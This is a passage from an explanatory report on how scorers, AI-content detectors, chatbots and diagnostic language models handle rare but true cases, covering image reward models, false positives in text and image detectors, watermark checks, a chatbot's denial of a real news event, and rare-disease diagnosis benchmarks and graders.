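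Some developers now add other rewards to offset the weaknesses of preference scores. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines PickScore with a reward model trained on about 5 million votes. It also adds a reward for requested content and a penalty for unwanted additions, because neither preference model explicitly checks whether a picture follows the prompt.

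### A scorer trained on the unusual picture

Roy and colleagues tried to fix the scorer by training Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, on ProtoBias pairs to give the correct picture a higher score. The resulting scorer, ProtoScore, chose correctly in 91% to 98% of test pairs, better than the human raters. It took less than 4 minutes to score a set of pictures that took GPT-5 about five and a half hours.

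The high accuracy is weak evidence that the scorer checks the branches, because the unusual picture is always the correct one and a scorer could do well by learning to prefer unusual pictures. ProtoScore's weak agreement with the human raters is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it. If both choose the correct picture this often, they must agree on at least 73% of pairs, but measures that adjust for chance agreement can still be low when nearly all the choices are the same.

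Results on other tests suggest that ProtoScore isn't relying only on that shortcut. Each Winoground example has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and a scorer must match them all correctly. ProtoScore did so for 64% of the examples, VQAScore for 46%, and PickScore for 7%. VQAScore works by asking a vision-language model whether the picture shows the text. A general preference for unusual pictures wouldn't help on Winoground, because each picture has to score higher than the other picture for one caption and lower for the other caption.

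ProtoScore was less successful at predicting how people rate pictures in general. On TIFA160, a set of pictures with human ratings, it ranked 68.4% of pairs as people did, slightly below VQAScore's 71.2%. Roy and colleagues built ProtoScore by training Qwen3-VL-4B, but their published comparison doesn't include the original model, so some or all of ProtoScore's advantage on Winoground may come from that model.

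## Detectors that call real things fake

Image scorers rate how well a picture fits a prompt, while detectors only decide whether an item is authentic. A genuine photo flagged as fake is a false positive, however strange the scene. Which genuine items a detector flags depends mostly on what it compares them with.

### What the detector compares an item with

An anomaly-based detector learns only from authentic items and flags whatever is too unlike them. Of the common designs, it is the most likely to reject rare truths. Suppose its developer sets the cutoff so that it flags 1% of 10,000 authentic photos. Those 100 photos are the ones least like the rest. If 50 of the 10,000 show something very unusual, such as ball lightning, and all 50 fall past the cutoff, the detector flags every unusual photo and only 0.5% of the ordinary ones, a difference that the overall false-positive rate of 1%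 doesn't show.

"Unlike" here means different in whatever the detector measures. A detector that measures the fine noise from a camera's sensor might accept the photo of ball lightning and flag an ordinary photo from an unfamiliar camera.

Many image detectors instead learn from labeled real and fake pictures, and pick up whatever separates the two sets. Some look for traces that image generators leave when they build a large picture from a small one. A detector trained this way can reject a genuine photo that happens to share a trait with the fakes in its training data, even if the photo is ordinary. Other detectors check how closely an image generator can reproduce a picture, on the theory that generators are best at reproducing their own kind of output. These may flag genuine pictures as fake if they are easy to reproduce.

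### Essays flagged for predictable wording

Likelihood-based detectors of AI text use a similar idea. They flag text with low perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns its words high probability on average. This works because chatbots tend to choose probable words. The story-writing experiments in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that post-training can strengthen this tendency.

These detectors penalize typical text, while human raters tend to reward it. A surprising fact should raise a passage's perplexity and make it look more human. The writers at risk of being wrongly flagged are those who use common words in simple sentences.

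In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that AI-text detectors mislabel the work of many people writing in a second language as AI-generated. Seven detectors together misclassified more than half of a set of essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven got wrong had lower perplexity than the others. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reproduces the study as a chapter.

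Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT improve the word choices in the TOEFL essays. The detectors flagged far fewer of the revised essays, even though a machine had now written part of the text. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary in the eighth-graders' essays, the detectors flagged more of them. This is good evidence that word choice affects which essays detectors flag, but it isn't evidence about how they treat surprising content.

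The gap between the two groups of essays is harder to interpret. *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that non-native writers' higher scores may come from their subject matter, disciplinary conventions or personal habits rather than their command of English. Its remedy is to compare original and edited versions of the same text, which keeps the content and author constant.

Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, replied to the 2023 study that its detector's results differed significantly between the two groups only for texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), which reports this reply, also describes anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writers' styles for AI. It adds that a wrong verdict is hard to contest. A plagiarism checker can show the passage it flagged as copied,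 but an AI detector returns only a label and a score.

Newer detectors do much better, at least on polished prose. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on 495 passages by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 of those were fiction. GPTZero relies on perplexity and how much it varies across a text, so a detector that uses perplexity doesn't have to produce many false positives.

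The detectors flagged none of the 99 writers, but as many as about 3% of similar writers could still be at risk of being falsely flagged. More importantly, these were established authors, not the kind of writers the 2023 detectors misjudged, and Epoch AI didn't test non-native writers separately. The detectors it tested caught nearly all the AI text written from a basic prompt, but missed 10% to 18% of AI passages that imitated a particular author's style.

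### When the detector trains the generator

If a developer rewarded a language model for getting past a perplexity detector, the model would learn to write less typical text. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), a well-established method of generating images, also train a model to get past a detector. One network, the generator, makes pictures. Another, the discriminator, is given both real and generated pictures and estimates the probability that each is real. The two train together, so the generator changes its pictures to get higher scores while the discriminator learns to detect the new ones. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) describes GANs as the technology that established photorealistic fake faces, before diffusion models took over most high-quality image generation.

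With equal numbers of real and generated pictures in training, a perfect discriminator would give a picture this score:

score = frequency among real pictures / (frequency among real pictures + frequency among generated pictures)

Rarity alone doesn't lower this score. If axolotls appear in 0.01% of real pictures but only 0.001% of generated ones, an axolotl picture scores 0.01 / 0.011, or about 0.91. If dogs appear in 10% of real pictures and 15% of generated ones, a dog picture scores only 0.40. The perfect discriminator gives higher scores to whatever the generator makes too rarely, which is the opposite of a typicality bias.

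An actual discriminator learns from examples, and few of them are rare ones. If it trains on 64 real pictures at a time, an axolotl appears about once in every 156 batches. The discriminator's score for axolotls will therefore depend largely on what it learned from other animals, and could be too high or too low.

Even a perfect discriminator wouldn't guarantee that the generator learns to make axolotls. The generator learns only from the scores of pictures it produces, so if one in 100,000 is an axolotl, it almost never receives that 0.91. If it produces none, it gets no direct signal that anything is missing. This partly explains the mode collapse that GANs are known for.

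The discriminator does lower its score for a subject when the generator produces too much of it. If dogs rise to 40% of the generator's output, their score falls to 0.20. A reward model that stays fixed during training doesn't adjust this way and will keep rewarding the same dog. In practice, though, a generator trained against a discriminator can avoid the lower score by switching to another common subject, without ever producing the rare ones.

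This reasoning explains how a GAN can fail to generate rare subjects even if its discriminator is unbiased. To show that actual discriminators score rare real pictures fairly, researchers would need to compare the scores those discriminators give to real pictures of common and rare subjects.

### Phone photos and old thresholds

The largest recent test of false positives in detectors for finished pictures used ordinary snapshots. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) collected about a million smartphone photos from the web and ran twelve detectors on a sample of 9,115 (only 738 for one slow detector). Eleven were published methods, and the twelfth was their own variant of one of these. They treated every photo as real, so they counted any flag as a false positive.

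A detector scores each picture and calls it fake if the score is above a chosen threshold. Von Stryk and Keuper set the threshold so that the share of real pictures wrongly flagged equaled the share of fakes missed. They did this once with fakes from an older GAN and once with NTIRE 2026, a benchmark that includes output from modern generators. Five detectors looked usable with the GAN threshold, flagging at most 11% of the phone photos, but the same five flagged 17% to 91% with the NTIRE threshold.

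In the table, AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random real picture, so 0.5 is guessing.

| Detector | AUC on modern fakes | Phone photos flagged, old threshold | Phone photos flagged, modern threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.60 | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| CLIP-RB | 0.52 | 6.1% | 42.9% |
| IAPL | 0.51 | 2.1% | 89.3% |
| CNNDetection | 0.47 | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| Effort | 0.46 | 3.6% | 91.3% |

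Much of the increase comes from how the thresholds were set. If a detector can't tell real pictures from fakes, setting its threshold where the two error rates are equal makes both about 50%. With AUCs this close to 0.5, all five detectors must also wrongly flag roughly half of the real pictures in the NTIRE benchmark. UnivFD and CLIP-RB therefore seem to flag phone photos about as often as other real pictures, and CNNDetection flags them less often. Only IAPL and Effort look clearly worse on phone photos.

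The low rates at the old threshold don't show that UnivFD can tell real pictures from fakes, because at that setting it also detects almost no modern fakes. When von Stryk and Keuper allowed each detector to flag 5% of the real pictures in the benchmark, none caught more than 13.5% of the fakes.

The other seven detectors flagged 38% to 98% of the phone photos even at the old threshold. The modern threshold lowered the rate for three of them, but it stayed above 50%.

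These results don't show that detectors penalize rare scenes. The most common camera in the collection is the iPhone 6, and most of the photos come from phones sold before 2018. Keuper argued in an earlier position paper that newer phones would cause more false alarms because they use neural networks to clean up and merge images. In this sample, heavier processing was associated with more false alarms for two detectors, fewer for four, and no clear difference for six. But only 212 photos in the full collection came from phones released in 2021 or later, so the idea remains untested on the newer phones it mainly concerned.

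The study's one result on unusual conditions concerns lighting. For ten of the twelve detectors, the false-positive rate varied by less than 8 percentage points between dim and bright photos. The false-positive rate of one detector, AIDE, was 25 points higher in very low light. The study didn't analyze how unusual the subject of each photo was.

### Why most flags can be wrong

False positives make up a larger share of a detector's flags when fakes are rare. Suppose 1% of photos are fake, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 17% of real photos, about the lowest rate at the modern thresholds. Out of 10,000 photos, it would flag 90 fakes and 1,683 real ones, so about 95% of its flags would be wrong. The table shows the same calculation for larger shares of fakes.

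| Share of photos that are fake | Fakes flagged | Real photos flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 1,683 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 1,530 | 63% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 850 | 16% |

Assuming that a detector catches 90% of fakes is generous, since CNNDetection, the source of the 17% figure, does worse than guessing on modern fakes. Even at that rate, most of the detector's flags in the first row would be right only if it flagged fewer than 1% of real photos.

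By Bayes' rule, a flag in that row raises the probability that a photo is fake from 1% to about 5%. Someone who treats the flag as proof doubts the photo far more than the evidence warrants. This mistake comes from ignoring the fact that most of the photos are real, so it can affect a photo of something common, like a birthday cake, as easily as one of something rare, like a meteorite.

Benchmarks can encourage this error because they contain so many fakes. In the NTIRE sample, 64% of the pictures were fake. Deshmukh and colleagues deliberately built a set of 79 fakes and 21 real pictures to compare 36 detectors. They note that a program answering "fake" every time would be 79% accurate on this set, so they ranked detectors by a measure that gives such a program zero. They also found that some detectors ranked pictures well from real to fake but had a badly placed default threshold, so a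 customer using the default setting would get worse verdicts than the detector's scores allow.

### Photographs from a war

War photographs come closer to testing how detectors handle unusual scenes. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five commercial detectors in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, a report for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They used 15 authentic images related to the war between the United States and Iran, from sources such as Reuters and the Associated Press.

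The five detectors called the 15 images AI-generated in 10 of 75 verdicts, or 13%. ScamAI was wrong about six images, ZeroGPT about three and AI or Not about one, while Hive and Sightengine made no errors. With so few images, these rates are very uncertain. ScamAI's true error rate on images like these could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%.

ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, said that real images can resemble synthetic ones if they have unusual lighting, high contrast or blur, and that photos from conflict zones often have several of these. But he also blamed resizing and compression, which affect photos of common scenes as well as rare ones. Blachez and colleagues didn't include ordinary photos from the same news agencies, so we can't tell from the audit which of these causes mattered.

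A detector that avoids false positives can miss fakes. Sightengine recognized all 15 real images but caught only five of 15 versions that an AI tool had heavily altered. The trade-off varies by detector, though. AI or Not caught all 15 altered versions and wrongly flagged just one real image.

A single wrong flag can help someone deny a real event. During the war, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumors that he had been killed or maimed. People who wanted to keep the rumors going shared a result from Hive that gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated. Other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. Blachez and colleagues suspect that a light edit, which blurred the background, triggered the detector, and nothing suggests that the detector reacted to how surprising the video was.

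When Blachez and colleagues used AI tools only to improve the lighting and blur the backgrounds of the 15 war images, the detectors labeled between 27% and 93% of the results AI-generated. These labels are false positives if the question is whether the scene happened, but not if the question is whether anyone used AI on the file.

### Google's watermark detector

A watermark detector checks a picture for a hidden signal instead of comparing it with other pictures, so how likely the scene is should make no difference. Google's SynthID, for example, adds an invisible signal to images that Google's AI tools make or edit. The main weakness of this method is that it can miss AI images from tools that don't add the signal.

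In practice, watermark detectors have flagged real images as AI-generated. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, described a July 2026 fault in the detector built into Google's Gemini chatbot. If a user checked several files in one chat, Gemini gave all the later files the same result as the first, so a real photo uploaded after an AI-generated picture was also labeled AI-generated. Google fixed the fault within the month.

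On October 7, Google opened the detector to everyone on a separate website. Kohli (2026) announced it in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* as a way to check for content made with tools from Google or its partners. Novak (2026) lists the partners as OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*.

Two weeks later the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that the tool had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. Full Fact calls the images "apparently real", which is sensibly cautious because a politician may not know how an assistant changed a photo before it was posted. The five cases also don't give an error rate. Whatever caused the flags, a watermark detector can't judge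 whether a scene is improbable.

A label that covers both creating and editing an image can mislead people even when it is accurate. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), suggests that verification sites show where in a picture an edit was made. It also warns of "reversal" attacks, in which someone deliberately makes authentic material appear synthetic, and recommends that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results.

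### Chatbots that deny real events

People also use chatbots to check whether something happened, and an event's improbability could itself affect the answer. The best-known case followed the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by United States forces in January 2026. Hours after the raid, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", and the AI search engine Perplexity replied that Maduro was still president and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot didn't make the mistake.

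CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an article from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, concludes that ChatGPT made the error because it failed to recognize that it needed to search the web. The training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, but the article argues that outdated knowledge can't fully explain the error. When the Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5, two days after the raid, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time. Chatbots don't search for every question because searching is slow and expensive.

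The event's improbability may have affected that decision. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to it. The system may have found the event implausible, but it could just as well have reacted to the question's wording or context. AI companies don't disclose how their systems make these choices, so the public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

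Even without a search, the flat denial was a mistake in reasoning. Training data that ends in 2024 contains no reports of a 2026 raid whether or not the raid took place, so the missing reports have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are no evidence against it. The low base rate for capturing presidents and the number of hoaxes people ask chatbots about justified some doubt. That doubt justified an answer like "I have no record of this and would need to check", especially from a product that could have checked.

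To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask chatbots, in equally plain words, about pairs of events from the same day, one astonishing and one routine. Outdated knowledge would affect both events equally. If the chatbots denied the astonishing events more often, or searched for them less often, that would suggest improbability was a cause.

Chatbots also accept things that are false. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models gave misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. Novak describes a case in which plausibility may have misled Gemini. A picture showed Donald Trump on a golf course with the Texas politician Ken Paxton and Grimace, the purple McDonald's mascot. Gemini replied that someone had added Grimace to a real photo of the two men, but the whole picture was AI-generated.

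## Diagnosing rare diseases

Medical cases are better than news photos for checking whether doubt about an answer that is true but rare is justified, because researchers know roughly how common many diseases are and a patient's records preserve much of the evidence the doctor had.

Medical students learn to consider common conditions first. The usual saying is that anyone who hears hoofbeats should expect horses, not zebras. The rule works on average because far more people have the common conditions, as in the opening example of a 1-in-10,000 disease. It also spares most patients tests they don't need.

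But doctors can easily take the rule too far, because rare diseases are common as a group. A disease typically counts as rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 3.5% to 5.9% of people have one of more than 7,000 such diseases. If 5% of people each had one of 7,000 equally common diseases, each disease would affect about 7 people in a million. So even when a doctor is right to doubt each particular rare disease, it can be wrong to assume that the patient has none of them.

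### Years without a diagnosis

Published figures for the delay in diagnosis vary. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a diagnostic model called RaDaR, cites an average wait of 6.2 years for a confirmed diagnosis. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites 4 to 8 years. The RareLens paper reports that more than 70% of patients first get at least one incorrect or delayed diagnosis. *RareAlert* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by the RareLens team rather than the RaDaR team, reports more than 70% for misdiagnosis alone, so it's unclear how many of these patients were told they had the wrong disease.

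The RaDaR team also measured the delay directly, for 113 patients at two Chinese hospitals. On average, 46 months passed between the first symptoms and the visit at which a doctor first suspected the right disease. About 40 of those months came before the patient reached the hospital, and 96% of the patients had already seen doctors elsewhere. The waits varied widely (the standard deviation was 70 months), so a few very long ones must have raised the average. The team included only patients who had had several visits without a diagnosis, so 46 months overstates the wait for rare-disease patients in general.

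Rare diseases are hard to diagnose partly because doctors consider common conditions first. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) also lists doctors' limited knowledge of rare diseases as a cause. Sometimes the standard test can't detect the disease. One of the 113 patients had had fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body for 16 years, and genetic tests on blood had found nothing. The mutation responsible is often present only in the affected tissue. Doctors considered the right diagnosis at the fourth visit, and a biopsy later supported it. RaDaR proposed the same diagnosis when the researchers ran it on the record of the first visit.

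### What models get right

Published accuracy on rare diseases ranges from below 1% for some small models to more than 80%, and it depends heavily on the information the model is given.

Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) report some of the lower results in *MIMIC-RD*. They based their test on real hospital notes because earlier tests had mostly used tidy case descriptions. They had a language model search for rare diseases in the notes of 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of American hospital records. Four medical students checked what it found, and the team kept the 145 patients for whom at least three students agreed. Five openly available models then received a list of each patient's symptoms and findings, about 128 items on average, and named the ten most likely rare diseases.

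The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, named the right disease first 20% of the time and included it in its ten guesses 40% of the time. Scores on the ten-guess measure were about 35% lower than in an earlier study. But the prompt asked only for rare diseases, so the test can't show whether models tend to guess common ones instead.

Eiz AlDin and colleagues attribute most of the misses to poor ranking, because the patients usually had at least one finding from the disease's known profile. That is weak evidence, since they also note that a single finding can belong to more than 1,000 rare diseases. The models did better when a patient's findings overlapped substantially with the profile. In many of the missed cases, the listed findings may not have been enough to identify the disease, so a low rank for the right answer would have been reasonable.

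Reducing a record to a list of symptoms also discards a lot of evidence. Yang and colleagues tested this with RareSeek-R1, a 70-billion-parameter model they trained on rare-disease records, textbooks and case reports. On 4,306 hospital records, its first guess was right 68.4% of the time with the full text and 19.2% with only a standardized list of symptoms. For example, a prescription for sildenafil can point to a rare form of high blood pressure in the lungs, but it isn't a symptom, so the list omits it. RaDaR's accuracy fell similarly at three hospitals, from 67–84% with full text to 29–56% with symptoms alone. The low scores on MIMIC-RD may therefore be due as much to the symptom lists as to the models.

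RareSeek-R1 did better than general models on full records. OpenAI's o1 got 48.7% of the 4,306 diagnoses right, and on 283 records from other hospitals, GPT-5 got 57.8% right and RareSeek-R1 got 71.9%. RareSeek-R1 also got 47.5% right when given only the patient's main complaint, which suggests that it had learned which diseases to expect, since that score would be remarkable if thousands of diseases were equally plausible. The 4,306 records came from the same institutions as its training records, so it could have learned which rare diseases those hospitals see most. That would be a legitimate use of base rates, but it would help less in an ordinary clinic.

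Yang and colleagues also had nine physicians diagnose 110 patients from their records, without looking anything up. Two weeks later, the physicians reviewed the same records with access to RareSeek-R1's reasoning. This version of the model could look up links between genes, symptoms and diseases in a database.

| Who made the diagnosis | Right without help | Right with the model's help |
|---|---|---|
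| Junior physicians | 37.6% | 54.5% |
| Mid-level physicians | 47.9% | 59.7% |
| Senior physicians | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| RareSeek-R1 with the database | 58.2% | |

Some of the improvement may come from seeing the cases a second time, because no group reread the records without the model.

The RaDaR trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning physicians to use either internet search alone or internet search plus RaDaR. Of 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, 76 finished. Each diagnosed five cases from their own specialty, first without assistance and then with their assigned tools. The two groups had similar accuracy without assistance (11.5% and 13.3%). Accuracy rose to 28.0% with internet search alone and 49.4% with RaDaR added, a difference of 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11 to 32). Both groups took just under four minutes per case.

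The physicians who used RaDaR also gave high confidence ratings to 66% of their incorrect diagnoses, compared with 27% in the other group. Because the trial measured accuracy on rare diseases, it doesn't show whether they would start diagnosing rare diseases in patients who have common ones.

### Rare in patients or rare in text

If models mark down rare diseases, their accuracy should fall as diseases get rarer. It often does, but the reason is disputed.

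*MoBayes* (2026) sorted 49 diseases into thirds by how common they are. GPT-5.4 working alone did much worse on the rarest third and declined to answer more often. A hybrid system performed about equally well on all three. It uses a language model to handle the conversation and a separate program to apply Bayes' rule, using tables of how strongly each symptom is associated with each disease. The paper attributes GPT-5.4's weaker performance on rare diseases to medical text, which discusses some diseases far more than others. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it because the two systems differ in many other ways.

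A disease that few patients have can still be written about often, so *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tries to separate rarity among patients from rarity in text. Small language models named the right disease first in 0.7% to 4.6% of cases of ultra-rare diseases, compared with about 24% for a search tool. The accuracy gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases was about 16 percentage points, and it was still 15 to 17 points when the researchers compared diseases that appear about equally often in text.

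The researchers stop short of concluding that accuracy depends on how many patients have a disease and not on how often texts mention it. The less rare diseases in their data include a few very famous ones, and fame is hard to measure fully by counting mentions. They also cite another 2026 study that found no drop in accuracy as prevalence fell and attributed differences in accuracy to how often medical papers mention a disease.

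The RaDaR paper compares versions of a smaller model trained on real case reports, with and without artificial cases that a language model wrote from disease descriptions. The real reports covered only 3.5% of diseases that affect fewer than one person in a million, and adding the artificial cases raised that to 33%. Accuracy on this group rose by 7.3 percentage points, the largest gain for any level of prevalence. Only the amount of training text had changed, not the rarity of the diseases, so at least part of the weakness on very rare diseases comes from missing knowledge, which more text can supply, rather than a penalty for being improbable.

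Some missed diagnoses look more like a bias toward common diseases. In *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025), eight of ten models failed to diagnose scrub typhus in a patient with a fever. Scrub typhus is a bacterial infection spread by mite larvae, and its early symptoms resemble those of many ordinary infections. It is common in parts of Asia, so its likelihood depends on where the patient has been. One case can't show whether the models lacked the knowledge, missed a clue or relied too heavily on the base rate.

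### Cases from journals and patients from clinics

Doctors publish case reports about patients who were unusual. A model that guesses rare diseases too readily will therefore do well on published cases and badly on ordinary patients. The effect follows from the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule:

odds in the test set = odds among patients × (chance that a rare case is selected ÷ chance that a common case is selected)

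Suppose that among people with a certain set of symptoms, 1 has a rare disease for every 99 who have a common one. If a journal is 1,000 times as likely to publish a rare case as a common one, the odds that a published case is the rare disease are 1,000 to 99, or about 10 to 1. Two very crude strategies would then score as follows.

| Strategy | Right in the clinic | Right in the journal |
|---|---|---|
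| Always guess the common disease | 99% | 9% |
| Always guess the rare disease | 1% | 91% |

Neither strategy uses the evidence about the individual patient, yet each scores very well on one of the tests. A model that recognizes a journal case is right to raise the probability of a rare disease, because publication is evidence of one, but it would be wrong to carry that expectation over to a clinic.

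Many medical tests for AI come from such sources. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) uses 176 cases from the television series *House M.D.*, whose plots depend on the diagnosis being a surprise. Four models diagnosed between 16% and 39% of those cases correctly. Published cases also give a model an advantage, because the doctor who writes one already knows the answer and tends to include the details that point to it, and because the report may have been in the model's training data.

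Tests made up entirely of rare-disease patients can't reveal the opposite error, proposing a rare disease for someone who has a common one. RaDaR was trained and tested only on rare-disease cases, and its artificial training cases deliberately evened out how often each disease appeared. This helps with the rarest diseases but removes information about which diseases are likely. RaDaR's published results don't show how it would respond to a patient with ordinary migraine.

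The RareAlert study included patients with and without rare diseases, and 24% of its 158,666 cases were rare. Ten language models scored the risk of a rare disease from what a doctor would know at a first visit. The models gave rare cases higher scores on average, but about 26% of the scores in each group fell between 75 and 80, so a score in that range did not help distinguish rare cases from the others. About 24% of the cases with such scores were rare, the same share as in the whole collection. A doctor who read the score as a 75% to 80% chance of a rare disease would therefore have greatly overestimated the risk. The overestimate would be even larger in an ordinary clinic, where rare diseases make up a much smaller share of cases.

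The team's own system, also called RareAlert, learned to combine the ten models' judgments. It flagged 77.8% of the rare cases and only 6.5% of the others. However, the team looked for rare cases in published case reports and took many of the remaining records from a hospital database. If most of the non-rare cases came from the hospital, a system could do well partly by recognizing how case reports are written.

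### How graders treat a diagnosis

An AI judge could add its own bias when it scores a diagnosis. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison with doctors in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*. They collected 539 cases from a public hospital in Johannesburg, and panels of two specialists agreed on reference diagnoses for 300 of them. Ten models diagnosed the patients, and three of the models also served as a jury, scoring all the answers from 1 to 5. None of the three systematically favored its own diagnoses.

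The jury was about one point stricter than the specialists on average, but it ranked answers similarly, with a correlation of 0.68 for diagnostic accuracy. A second panel of doctors, who rescored 30 of the answers, had a correlation of only 0.40 with the specialists. The jury may have been stricter because it never saw the patient's record. It had only the reference diagnosis and the answer, so it couldn't recognize a different diagnosis that the record also supported.

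Bassett and colleagues corrected the jury's scores by learning which specialist score each jury score usually corresponded to. This removes the average difference between the jury and the specialists but wouldn't remove a bias against rare diagnoses. Suppose the jury scored correct common diagnoses 0.8 points too low and correct rare ones 1.5 points too low. The correction uses only the score, so it would raise a 3 by the same amount whether the diagnosis was common or rare, and correct rare diagnoses would still be scored too low relative to correct common ones.

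The reference diagnoses can also be wrong. In 20 cases where most models disagreed with the specialists, the most senior panels reviewed both sets of answers, and their verdicts suggested that the models had done better. A jury that follows the original reference would have penalized the models' answers.

In *ClinicalBench*, Stinard (2026), an emergency physician, compared a keyword-matching program's grades with his own for 240 answers to questions about patients' records. The program wrongly rejected 97 answers and wrongly accepted 13. Stinard traced 63% of the wrongful rejections to errors in the reference answers. In one recurring error, the software that wrote the references treated "history of" heart failure as meaning that the patient had recovered, while doctors use the phrase for a condition that persists.

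Stinard designed the test and built the system it evaluates, but two outside physicians found a higher share of faulty references than he did (61% to 64%, compared with 56%). However, the questions are about the contents of a patient's record, not which disease explains the symptoms. The result is therefore a reason for caution about automatic references, but provides little evidence about how evaluators treat rare answers.

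Faulty reference labels can even reward a model for diagnosing a rare disease too often. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) reports that when a disease is rare, errors in AI-made labels mainly distort a model's measured sensitivity, which is the share of sick patients it detects. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and an AI labels all 100 correctly but also labels 1% of the healthy patients as sick. The reference then lists 199 patients as sick, though 99 of them are healthy. A model that diagnosed every patient correctly would detect only 100 of the 199, for a measured sensitivity of about 50%. It could raise that score only by diagnosing the disease in healthy people.

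AI judges can be more lenient than doctors. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted half of the user's last message in medical conversations and checked whether chatbots noticed that something was missing. Four AI judges credited 66% to 84% of 50 responses with appropriate caution, while two independent clinicians credited 52% and 70%. Afrasyab didn't test whether lenient judging is a particular problem for rare diseases, but it could be, because many of them are missed when someone confidently diagnoses a common disease from incomplete information.

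The clearest rule against rarer answers is in one of RaDaR's tests, which GPT-4o scored. It gave 2 points for the reference diagnosis or a synonym, 1 point for a slightly broader category, and nothing for an answer more specific than the reference. A subtype can't be more common than its parent disease, so this rule gives partial credit for erring toward the more common answer but none for erring toward the rarer one. The reason for the rule is that a more specific answer asserts something the reference doesn't confirm, but if the patient has the subtype, the most accurate answer gets zero.

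None of these results shows that graders penalize correct diagnoses for being rare. The studies measure how strict graders are overall, or how they handle faulty references and missing information. To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers could compare scores for correct common and rare diagnoses that the records support equally well. They would need to make the comparison both with and without a reference answer, because a disease's rarity is less likely to affect a judge that only has to match two names.

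### Listing a disease that is probably absent

Doctors don't only choose the likeliest diagnosis. They also keep a list of possibilities to investigate, and a disease can belong on that list even if the patient probably doesn't have it. Investigating is worthwhile when

probability of the disease × benefit of catching it > probability of its absence × cost of looking

In the opening example, a patient with suggestive symptoms but no test result had about a 5% chance of having the disease. Testing is worthwhile if catching the disease does more than 19 times as much good as an unnecessary test does harm. A blood test for a curable disease usually meets that threshold easily, but a risky biopsy for an untreatable one may not, although some patients value a diagnosis for its own sake or for what it means for their family.

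The same reasoning changes the order of the list. These invented numbers are for a patient with a fever who was recently in an area with scrub typhus, which a common antibiotic can treat.

| Possible cause | Probability | Benefit of catching it now (0 to 100) | Probability × benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral infection that will pass | 85% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 12% | 50 | 6.0 |
| Scrub typhus | 3% | 80 | 2.4 |

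The viral infection is by far the most likely cause but the least urgent to identify. Scrub typhus moves up to second place even though its probability is only 3%. This ranking does not account for the cost of testing for it.

Most scores for diagnostic models ignore the consequences of a diagnosis. MIMIC-RD gives credit if the right disease is among ten guesses, and the main RaDaR measure allows five. Neither deducts points for wrong guesses, so a model can include unlikely diseases without penalty. But both also count a missed curable disease the same as a missed incurable one. Bassett and colleagues come closer to accounting for consequences by separately scoring how much harm could follow from acting on a diagnosis. However, they measure that harm against the reference diagnosis, so a model gets no credit for suggesting a sensible precaution against a disease that turned out to be absent.

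Stinard's safety score, by contrast, deducts twice as much for reporting that an absent condition is present as for other errors. If a model loses 1 point for missing a condition and 2 for wrongly asserting it, it should assert the condition only when the probability is above two-thirds. That may be sensible for statements about what a patient's record contains, where a false entry can lead to the wrong treatment. But applying the same penalty to a list of possible diagnoses would remove almost every rare disease.

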